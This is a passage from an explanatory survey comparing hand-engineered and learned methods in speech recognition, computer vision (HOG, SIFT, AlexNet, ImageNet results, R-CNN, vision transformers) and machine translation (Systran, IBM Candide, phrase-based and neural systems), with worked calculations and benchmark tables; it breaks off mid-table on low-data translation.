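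### Speech recognition in 2026

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compare 86 systems, with results updated to 27 March 2026. The main ranking averages word error rates over eight English tests, from audiobooks to business meetings, in clips of up to about 30 seconds. These systems show the main designs:

| System | How it writes text | Word error rate | Hours transcribed per hour |
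|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Large language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer, a relative of CTC | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |

The most accurate systems process the sound with a Conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention, and generate the text with a transformer. In many of them, the transformer is a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. It does the job of the HMM recogniser's separate language model, but as part of the network. CTC remains useful where speed matters most.

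Long recordings are still harder. The best system, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, gets 7.3% of words wrong on them, and Whisper Large v3 gets 11.2% wrong. The difficulty comes partly from length and partly from spontaneous speech, since these tests include many interviews and company earnings calls.

Supporting more languages can also reduce accuracy. When NVIDIA expanded its Canary model from four languages to 25, its English error rate rose from 6.5% to 7.2%. The lowest average error rate for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese is 2.7%, but those tests use recordings of people reading aloud, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary conversation.

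### What people still build in

These systems no longer use phonemes or a pronunciation dictionary, but some knowledge of speech remains. Whisper's input is still a spectrum on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. CTC assumes that letters appear in the same order as their sounds, which is true of speech but not of translation. In 2013, Deng and colleagues recommended applying convolution across neighbouring frequencies, because the frequency of the same sound varies with the length of the speaker's vocal tract.

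People also write rules for scoring the results. Before counting errors, the leaderboard removes punctuation and words like "um", and treats "zero" and "0" as the same. Its rules closely follow a set written for Whisper that lowered the measured error rate by up to half on some collections. Radford and colleagues warned that the Whisper rules might favour their own system, because they had developed the rules by looking for harmless differences that were counted as Whisper's errors.

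## Learned features against engineered features in computer vision

A program receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, which change with the light, the angle and the distance. Sutton names three things that earlier vision programs looked for in the grid. Edges are places where the brightness changes sharply. Generalised cylinders are solids swept out by a cross-section moving along an axis, such as a bottle formed by a circle that shrinks towards the neck. SIFT features, which David Lowe published in their best-known form in 2004, describe small patches of a picture by the directions of the edges in them. Sutton writes that researchers have now discarded all three. This is largely true of object recognition, but programs still use SIFT to work out where a camera stood.

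### The systems of about 2010

The leading recognition systems of 2010 described small patches of an image with hand-designed measurements, combined the measurements into one long list of numbers for the whole image, and gave the list to a trained classifier.

HOG, short for "histogram of oriented gradients", is the easiest of these measurements to follow. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 for finding people in photographs. Two sets of course slides, *Histogram of Oriented Gradients* and *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, set out the calculation for a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high:

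1. At every pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same vertically. If the differences are 30 and 40, the brightness changes with a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 in a direction of about 53°.
2. It divides the window into 8 × 16 cells of 8 × 8 pixels. In each cell, the pixels vote for nine directions, 20° apart, and stronger changes get larger votes. The pixel in the example gives about 42 of its 50 votes to the direction 50° and the other 8 to 70°.
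3. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2. There are 7 positions for a block across the window and 15 down it, or 105 in all. The program rescales the 4 × 9 = 36 numbers in each block to a standard size, so a dim photograph gives nearly the same result as a bright one.
4. It joins the blocks into a list of 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

A linear support vector machine then decides whether the window contains a person by comparing a weighted sum of the 3,780 numbers with a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold to separate windows with people from windows without them by as wide a margin as possible. The system learns only these 3,781 values. Its designers chose the cells, the nine directions, the overlap and the rescaling, and decided that the directions of edges matter more than colours. To search a whole photograph, the program slides the window across it and repeats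 this at several image sizes.

A SIFT descriptor is similar but covers a single patch. It has 4 × 4 cells with eight directions each, for a total of 128 numbers. The program first rotates and resizes the patch according to its contents, so it can match the same detail in a tilted or enlarged photograph.

One image can yield thousands of SIFT descriptors. To summarise them, a program can first sort the descriptors from many training images into, say, 4,000 groups of similar ones, known as visual words. It then counts how often each visual word occurs in the image, as one might count the words in a document. This loses the differences between descriptors in the same group. A Fisher vector keeps more detail by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, the bell-shaped curves used in older speech recognisers, to the training descriptors. For each Gaussian, it records how the image's descriptors differ from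 the centre and the usual spread. With 256 Gaussians and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, this gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per image.

These systems learned their later stages (the visual words, the Gaussians and the classifier) from data, but like the speech recognisers of 2009, they started from measurements that people had designed.

### The same steps with learned filters

HOG's first step is a convolution, because it applies the same small filter at every place in the image. The horizontal filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. On a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90, it gives 0, 80 and 80 for the three middle pixels, which marks the edge. A convolutional layer does the same calculation with learned weights.

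Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its first layers have a counterpart for each step of HOG:

| Purpose | HOG | Start of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Detect local patterns | Two fixed filters, horizontal and vertical | 96 learned filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours |
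| Process each result | Sorts it into nine directions | Replaces negative values with zero |
| Summarise neighbouring places | Adds up the votes in each cell | Keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 group |
| Reduce the effect of contrast | Rescales each block | Reduces values where nearby filters also respond strongly |

Sharing filters greatly reduces the number of weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image would need 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights. A filter needs only 11 × 11 × 3 = 363, and it applies the same weights across the whole image, so all 96 filters have 34,848 weights in total.

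The more important difference from HOG is that a network can stack such layers. The second layer applies its filters to the output of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, compare SIFT and HOG to cells in the first visual area of the cortex, and point out that the brain recognises objects several stages later. They also note that AlexNet's first filters respond to edges in particular directions and to contrasting colours, so the network had learned the features that people used to design by hand.

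### Why convolutional networks remained a minority method

Convolutional networks were over 20 years old by 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, from around 1980, had layers of local feature detectors modelled on the visual system, but no method for training them from labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. They used backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight in a many-layered network affects the error. Such networks were widely used in the 1990s, and some researchers later applied them to finding faces and pedestrians. According to Girshick and colleagues, the networks fell out of fashion when support vector machines arrived.

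Researchers favoured engineered features in the 2000s partly because collections of labelled images were small. Caltech 101, a standard test of the period, had 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images of each. A network with millions of weights can memorise a collection of that size without learning anything useful about new pictures, while a support vector machine using SIFT features has much less to learn. Convolutional networks were also too slow to train on large photographs with the hardware of the time.

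Many researchers had concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult, and most in computer vision believed that a vision system needed careful design by hand. In the prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's developers write that deep networks had failed earlier because they needed far more labelled data and computation.

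### ImageNet, 2010 to 2015

ImageNet, which supplied the data, took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and its images from the web. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the labels. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

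The yearly competition used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, the leading competition before it, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The 2015 result comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the others from Russakovsky and colleagues:

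| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | SIFT and a texture feature, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
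| 2015 | ResNet | Much deeper convolutional network | 3.57% |

In the 2012 classification test, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% when trained only on the competition's images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The better-known figure of 15.3% is for an entry that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors, and its error rate was slightly higher than that of the 2011 winner. The organisers had replaced 90 of the categories since 2011, so the two years are not exactly comparable, but engineered features had clearly stopped improving quickly. AlexNet also won the object-location test, with an error rate of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next team, although it used a simpler method to draw the box around the object.

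AlexNet had 60 million weights in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games, with 3 GB of memory each. Any university laboratory could afford this hardware. Labeling the 1.2 million images had taken much more human work, which supports Brooks's argument that learning moves the work elsewhere rather than removing it.

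The network also replaced negative values with zero, which made training several times faster than with the smooth functions that were then standard. A method called dropout switched off half the units at random in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. This reduced memorisation but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

The team also built in some knowledge about pictures. Training used random 224 × 224 sections of each 256 × 256 image and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though these were very similar. Without this step, the network memorised so much of the training data that the team would have had to make it much smaller. They also varied the colour and strength of the light, because an object stays the same in different lighting, and this cut the error rate for the network's first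 guess by more than one percentage point.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that even ImageNet is too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so a model needs prior knowledge to compensate. Convolution provides some of this knowledge, including the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

### How quickly the other teams switched

In 2013 the great majority of the 24 teams used convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. They included some of the teams that lost in 2012. The University of Oxford's group had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with SIFT and Fisher vectors. In 2014 it came second with 7.3%, using networks of up to 19 layers. The University of Amsterdam's group reduced its error rate from 29.6% to 12.1% over the same two years.

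Engineered features lasted a little longer in ImageNet's detection task, which began in 2013 and requires a program to find every object of 200 kinds. The Amsterdam team won that year with hand-designed colour descriptors, using a convolutional network only to adjust the scores at the end. The team's average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 22.6%. Google's team won in 2014 with 43.9%.

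The organisers had also enlarged the training set between those two years, so Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the causes. Retraining existing systems on the larger set added three to four points, and including pictures from the classification task added one to three. On the same data, Amsterdam's improvements to its method added almost six points. They concluded that the 21-point rise came from better methods as well as more data.

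A trained person misclassifies about 5% of the images in the classification task, and ResNet was the first winner to do better. Error rates varied widely between categories. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014, 121 categories, including red foxes, had no errors. The hardest categories, which included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants, had error rates of up to 41%. The organisers retired the classification task in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%.

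### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC provides a second measurement of the change. In its detection test, a program must draw a box around every object of 20 kinds and give each box a score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. Precision is the share of boxes scoring above a given threshold that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that those boxes find. Average precision is precision averaged over different levels of recall, and the final result is the mean of the average precision for the 20 kinds.

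The standard engineered method was the deformable part model, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues introduced in 2008. Mori, in *Human Detection*, presents it alongside HOG. The model has one HOG filter for the whole object and more detailed filters for its parts, and the parts can shift:

score = whole-object score + sum over parts of the best (part score − cost of shifting)

Suppose a wheel filter scores 3 at the wheel's expected position and 5 two cells lower, and the penalty for shifting is 0.25 times the square of the distance. The lower position scores 5 − 0.25 × 2² = 4 after the penalty, which is still more than 3, so the program puts the wheel there. People chose the HOG features and the number of parts, but the program learned the filters, expected positions and penalties from boxes around whole objects, without anyone marking the parts.

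Girshick, who had worked on part models himself, and his colleagues replaced the method with R-CNN, for "regions with convolutional network features". It works in four steps:

1. A program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, by merging neighbouring areas that look alike.
2. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels.
3. A network with AlexNet's design turns the region into 4,096 numbers.
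4. A support vector machine for each kind of object scores these numbers, and the program drops boxes that overlap heavily with a better one.

PASCAL VOC had too few pictures to train such a network from scratch. The team therefore used pretraining: the network first learned to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, and then continued training on regions from PASCAL VOC. The second stage added eight points. These are the results on the 2010 test:

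| System | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam | Visual words from SIFT | 35.1% |
| Part model with segmentation and context | HOG and others | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | Learned | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | Learned | 53.7% |

Progress from 2010 to 2012 had been slow, and came mostly from combining existing systems. The most informative comparison is between R-CNN and the Amsterdam system, because both used selective search. The learned features and their classifiers put R-CNN 15 points ahead, even before it corrected its boxes. The learned features were also more compact, with about 4,000 numbers per region against 360,000 for Amsterdam's. But R-CNN had learned from a million extra labelled images, so part of its lead came from the additional data.

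*Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) compared learned features with HOG within the part model's own framework. On the 2007 test, a part model using HOG scored 33.7% with its parts and 25.2% without them. A version that applied its filters to the output of a convolutional network scored 45.2%, even without separate part filters. Parts had helped the HOG model, and the network had apparently learned something that served the same purpose.

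R-CNN still depended on selective search, a hand-designed method. A rival network that predicted box positions directly scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN. Learned features alone did not guarantee a good result either. Most of the competing entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection task used convolutional networks in some way, but their scores varied widely. In 2015, a later version, Faster R-CNN, replaced selective search with a learned network.

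### Vision transformers and the price of locality

The assumption that nearby pixels belong together is built into every layer of a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this assumption in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a sentence, so even distant patches can influence each other from the first layer on. The network learns a code for each patch's position, but at the start of training these codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

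The team compared the transformer with ResNets, counting only the first guess as an answer, after pretraining on three collections:

| Collection | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition set | 1.3 million | ResNets ahead by a few points |
| Full ImageNet | 14 million | Transformers overtake |
| JFT, private to Google | 303 million | Transformers ahead |

In a separate test on parts of JFT, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million. With a few million images, the ResNet's assumption of locality helped make up for the lack of data, as the pronunciation dictionary had in speech recognition, but with hundreds of millions the network did better without it.

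The largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly, barely more than the best earlier network's 88.5%, but training it took about a fifth as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that differences in the training procedure could affect such comparisons. In a more controlled test, transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Adding convolutional layers at the start helped small transformers slightly but didn't help large ones.

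The trained transformer had learned much of what convolution builds in. Its position codes were similar for nearby patches and reflected the image's rows and columns. In its early layers, some parts of the network used only nearby patches, while others used most of the image. People still chose to cut the image into square patches and had to adjust the position codes by hand for images of a different size.

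### Learning without category labels

All these systems learned from labels. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves. Dosovitskiy and colleagues hid some patches of each image and trained a network to predict them. After further training with labels, the network classified 79.9% of ImageNet images correctly, two percentage points more than a network without this pretraining and four points fewer than one pretrained on a large labelled collection.

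Later methods reduced the need for labels much further. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. The network was trained to produce matching features for different sections of the same picture. Programs can use these features to classify images, outline objects or estimate distances, often without changing the network. Its designers still chose which changes to a picture should not affect the network's output, as AlexNet's developers did when they mirrored images and varied the light.

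Other models let the user say what to look for. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "red bicycle" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. R-CNN needed a separate classifier, trained on examples, for each kind of object. SAM 3 still relies on a great deal of labelling, which people and AI models did together.

### Where engineered geometry survives

Working out where a camera stood from its photographs still relies heavily on engineered methods. The rules of perspective are simple and nearly exact, unlike any rule about what a bicycle looks like. If a point is X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead, it appears

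x = f × X / Z

pixels to the right of the image's centre, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead appears at x = 200. If the camera moves one metre to the right, the point moves to x = 100. A program that matches enough points between photographs can reverse the calculation and find both the points and the cameras.

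COLMAP, a widely used free program that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, matches points using SIFT features by default. It then uses bundle adjustment, which shifts all the estimated cameras and points to minimise the squared distances between where the points should appear in the images and where they do appear. This part of vision therefore still uses SIFT some 20 years after Lowe's paper.

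Learned methods have recently become serious competitors. VGGT, a transformer that researchers at the University of Oxford and Meta presented in 2025, estimates the camera positions and the shape of a scene from one to hundreds of photographs in a single pass, usually within seconds. It has very little geometry built in, but some of the camera positions in its training data came from engineered programs. Its estimates also become more accurate when bundle adjustment refines them.

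## Machine translation from rules to statistics to neural networks

In the 2000s, statistical programs that learned from translated texts overtook machine translation programs that used rules written by linguists. Neural networks overtook the statistical programs about ten years later.

### The demonstration of 1954 and the report of 1966

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, six rules, and just over 60 sentences chosen in advance. The stem "ugl-", for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the ending, and the code on the ending "-a" selected "angle".

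Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computers might translate text in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical writing might need as many as 100 rules.

In 1966 a government committee known as ALPAC reported that this had not happened. Its chairman, John Pierce, later questioned speech recognition too. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the report, describes a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Readers of unedited machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human ones. The US Air Force employed 43 people to run its translation program and correct the output. According to the National Academies, another government service could have done the same work faster for less than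 half the price.

The committee also printed samples from four recent programs and remarked that the sentences from 1954 were easier to read. The 1954 program had translated simple, selected sentences, while the newer ones translated a real article on space biology. Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding for about 20 years.

### One sentence through Systran

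Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, went on to develop Systran commercially. The US Air Force began using it to translate Russian in 1969, and the European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976.

Systran was a transfer system. It analysed the source sentence, mapped its words and structures by rule, and generated a sentence in the target language. Pigott (1987), in *Systran Machine Translation Processing as an Example of Natural Language Understanding*, follows a long sentence that contains the words "Systran has already met the five basic criteria":

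1. Analysis: the program looks up every word and decides its part of speech. It works out that "has" is an auxiliary of "met", that "Systran" is the subject and that "criteria" is the object.
2. Transfer: the usual French for "meet" is "rencontrer", which would be wrong here. A dictionary rule says that if the object of "meet" is "criteria", the translation is "répondre" followed by "à".
3. Synthesis: so far the program has "Systran déjà répondre à le cinq de base critère". It now inflects the words and puts them in order, which gives "Systran a déjà répondu aux cinq critères de base".

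Analysis was the hardest stage. In the full sentence, 35 of the 86 words could be more than one part of speech. The English–French version had 83 routines for choosing the right part of speech, and a single word could require up to 900 tests, according to *How Does Systran Translate?* (Pigott, 1981).

### What each rule and language pair cost

Translation among n languages has n × (n − 1) directions, so the European Union's 11 official languages in 2001 made 110. *EC Systran* (Petrits, 2001) reports that the European Commission had developed 18 of these in 25 years and could not afford to develop them all. The same analysis of English served every target language, but people still had to enter vocabulary and transfer rules for each one. English–French, the oldest pair, had about 79,000 translations of single words and 70,000 of expressions. Greek–French, started in 1993, had 29,000 and 1,500.

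In 1994, Language Industry Monitor's *Systran at the Commission* put the cost of translating from Dutch into three languages at 300,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro). Seven years later, the European Commission's system still could not translate from Dutch.

Rules also failed in cases their writers had not foreseen. *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84* (Wheeler, 1984) describes a rule that gave unknown French words ending in "-ogue" the English ending "-ogist". It turned "radiologue" into "radiologist", but it would also have turned "pirogue", a canoe, into "pirogist". The Commission's version of Systran grew from 30,000 lines of program to about 100,000 in eight years, much of it to handle cases like these.

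A new rule could also break translations that had worked before. Gerber and Yang (1997) explain in *Systran MT Dictionary Development* that Systran therefore retested its programs on 1,000 to 6,000 sentences after each dictionary update. By 1997 its dictionaries held 2.4 million entries for 30 language pairs, and the company had added about one pair a year.

### Candide and its alignment models

Around 1989, researchers at IBM began applying the statistical methods of their speech recognisers to translation. Their program, Candide, translated French into English with the same noisy-channel formula, choosing the English sentence e with the largest P(e) × P(f|e) for a French sentence f. A trigram model again supplied P(e). The researchers estimated P(f|e) from 2,205,733 pairs of sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages.

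The sentence pairs do not show which words correspond, so the program had to estimate these links, called an alignment. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, describe five models, each of which started from the values learned by the one before:

- Model 1 learns the probability that an English word produces a given French word.
- Model 2 adds the positions of the two words in their sentences.
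- Model 3 adds the number of French words that an English word produces. "Not", for example, usually produces two, "ne" and "pas".
- Model 4 makes the positions depend on which of about 50 classes each word belongs to. The program formed these classes itself.
- Model 5 rules out impossible arrangements, such as two French words in the same place.

Training took about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on IBM's 15 workstations.

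Model 1 is simple enough to work through by hand. UMass Amherst's *Intro to NLP, CMPSCI 585, Fall 2014* (2014) uses three pairs of German and English phrases: "das Haus" and "the house", "das Buch" and "the book", and "ein Buch" and "a book". The model estimates t(f|e), the probability that the English word e produces the German word f. There are four German words, so every t starts at 0.25.

Training uses expectation-maximisation, as with hidden Markov models. In each round, the program divides every German word among the English words in its pair, in proportion to the current values of t. It adds up these shares over all pairs, and then calculates

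t(f|e) = total share of f that went to e / total share of all German words that went to e

In the first round all the values are equal, so every share is one half. "The" receives half of "das" twice, half of "Haus" once and half of "Buch" once, for a total of 2. The new value for "das" given "the" is therefore 1/2, and the values for "Haus" and "Buch" are 1/4 each.

In the second round, the shares are no longer all equal. In "das Buch", the value for "das" is 0.50 given "the" and 0.25 given "book", so "the" gets two thirds of "das". In "das Haus", the two values are equal, so "the" gets half. Its shares of "das" add up to 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. "The" also gets a third of "Haus" and a third of "Buch", which brings its total to 11/6. The new value for "das" given "the" is 7/6 divided by 11/6, which is 7/11, or about 0.64.

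| English | German | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | das | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| the | Haus, Buch (each) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| house | Haus | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| house | das | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| book | Buch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| book | das, ein (each) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| a | ein | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| a | Buch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

After one round, the program rates "Haus" and "das" as equally probable translations of "house". After two, it gives "Haus" the higher probability, because it has begun to match "das" with "the". Further rounds move the probabilities of the correct translations towards 1.

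Candide also contained a good deal of grammar. Before translation, hand-written rules replaced verbs with their infinitives and a tense marker, split "au" into "à le", and translated names and numbers separately. Other rules rearranged "my aunt's pen" in the training data to resemble "le stylo de ma tante". The IBM team adopted the same three stages as Systran, but used a learned model for the middle stage.

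### The evaluations of 1992 to 1994

DARPA, then called ARPA, funded Candide and compared it with commercial programs. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 round, in which the programs translated 22 French news and business articles. Eleven English speakers scored each sentence for fluency without seeing the original. They also judged how much of the meaning of an expert's translation was present (adequacy) and answered questions about some of the articles (comprehension).

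| Measure | Year | Systran | Candide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1992 | 0.466 | 0.511 |
| Fluency | 1993 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Adequacy | 1992 | 0.686 | 0.575 |
| Adequacy | 1993 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| Comprehension | 1993 | 0.813 | 0.729 |

Candide's translations were more fluent but lost more of the meaning. Its trigram model favoured common English word sequences, which probably explains the fluency. Candide was trained mainly on parliamentary debates, while the test used newspaper articles.

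The next round, in January 1994, included more commercial programs. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that one of them, XLT, beat Candide on all three measures, scoring 0.786 against 0.638 for adequacy. Systran came last of the French-to-English programs in comprehension, behind Candide. Within five years, the statistical method had come close to the best commercial programs but had not overtaken them.

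### Phrases and the first crossover

Candide's models translated word by word, so they had trouble with expressions of several words. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu published an influential version of phrase-based translation, which stores sequences of words with their translations. The program first uses models like IBM's to match the words of each training sentence with those of its translation. It then collects every pair of sequences whose words match only words in the other sequence, and counts how often each pair occurs. If "meet the criteria" often appears opposite "répondre aux critères", the program stores the pair without anyone writing a rule for it.

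To translate, the program tries many ways of dividing the sentence into phrases, translating the phrases and reordering them. It scores each result with the phrase probabilities, an n-gram model of the target language and a few other measures. A "phrase" here is any sequence of words. When Koehn and colleagues kept only the sequences that were grammatical units, such as complete noun phrases, the translations got worse.

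Och moved to Google, whose system came first in a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These are some of the BLEU scores:

| System | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Second-placed system | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Systran | 0.11 | 0.15 |

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, measures how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in human translations of the same text. A perfect match scores 1, or 100 on the scale many researchers use. Translations that are too short lose points.

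BLEU is biased against rule-based programs, which often pick correct words that differ from those in the human translation. Statistical programs learn the usual wording from similar texts, and their developers tune them to raise the score. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that people could prefer Systran's output to that of a statistical program with a much higher BLEU score. The NIST figures therefore overstate how far Systran trailed.

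Google had used Systran for most languages on its website. It introduced statistical translation for Arabic in 2006 and replaced Systran in the remaining languages in October 2007. That year its researchers described language models trained on up to two trillion words and found that translations kept improving as they added text.

Statistical programs probably first overtook rule-based ones in about 2005, for Arabic and Chinese, about 16 years after IBM started work on Candide. They took longer for some other languages. In 2009, human judges at WMT, then a yearly workshop where teams translated the same news articles, still placed rule-based programs among the best for English to German. Phrase-based programs handled some differences between English and German word order badly.

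### Encoder, decoder and attention

A phrase-based program was a collection of separately trained parts. In 2014 several groups replaced all of them with an encoder-decoder, a neural network that learns to translate as a single system. In the version by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, it works as follows:

1. The network turns each source word into a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the vectors one at a time and updates a summary of the sentence.
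3. The decoder starts from the finished summary and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first.
4. It picks a word, takes that word as its next input, and continues until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence.

Training raises the probability the network assigns to each word of the human translation. On WMT's 2014 English–French test, five of these networks together scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system of any kind.

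The basic design compressed the whole source sentence into one summary of fixed size, so it translated long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this with attention. For each word it writes, the decoder calculates a weight for every source word and uses these weights to average the source words' vectors. The weights link source words to translated words much as IBM's alignments did, except that the links vary in strength. Researchers soon used attention in speech recognition as well.

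The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention within each sentence as well, and has no recurrent network. From every word's vector it calculates three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that one word gives to another depends on the product of its own query and the other word's key:

weight = exp(q·k / √d) / sum of exp(q·k / √d) over all the words

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose the network is processing "met" in the phrase "met the criteria", and d is 4:

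| Word | q·k | q·k / √d | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| met | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| criteria | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 |

The result for "met" is 0.16 times its own value vector, plus 0.10 times that of "the" and 0.74 times that of "criteria". Most of the new vector comes from the verb's object, which is the information needed to choose "répondre" over "rencontrer". Systran used a dictionary rule to make this choice, but a transformer learns from its training sentences which words should influence each other.

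The complete network repeats this calculation many times:

1. It adds a code for each word's position, since attention alone ignores word order.
2. Eight sets of queries, keys and values run side by side, so a word can attend to its object in one set and its subject in another.
3. A small network processes each resulting vector separately. The encoder has six layers, each with steps 2 and 3.
4. The decoder has six similar layers. Its words attend to the words already written and to the encoder's output, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next word.

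A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which suits graphics processors. The largest version scored 28.4 BLEU on WMT's 2014 English–German test after three and a half days of training on eight of these processors. The best earlier result, from several networks combined, was 26.4.

### The second crossover, 2014 to 2016

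By then neural networks had already won. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh compared several years of English–German systems on the same test, from 2013. All but one were their own, and the neural system of 2015 came from the University of Montreal:

| Year | Phrase-based | Statistical with grammar | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
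| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In 2015 the leading system was a statistical one that also used grammatical structure, so knowledge of grammar had regained some value just before neural networks overtook statistical systems both with and without it. At WMT in 2016, Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and human judges ranked them first or joint first in seven among systems restricted to the official training data. A year later nearly all the entries were neural.

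Google announced its own neural system in September 2016. People who knew both languages rated translations of single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

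In ratings of single sentences, the neural system closed 88% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators for English to Spanish, and 60% for Chinese to English. Such ratings can't show mistakes that depend on the rest of the text, such as the wrong pronoun for a person named earlier. But Google replaced its phrase-based system in eight language pairs that November, only two years after the first competitive encoder-decoders.

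### When there was little data

Neural networks needed more translated text than the older methods. Koehn and Rebecca Knowles measured this in 2017 by training English–Spanish systems on larger and larger parts of one collection:

| Words of training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
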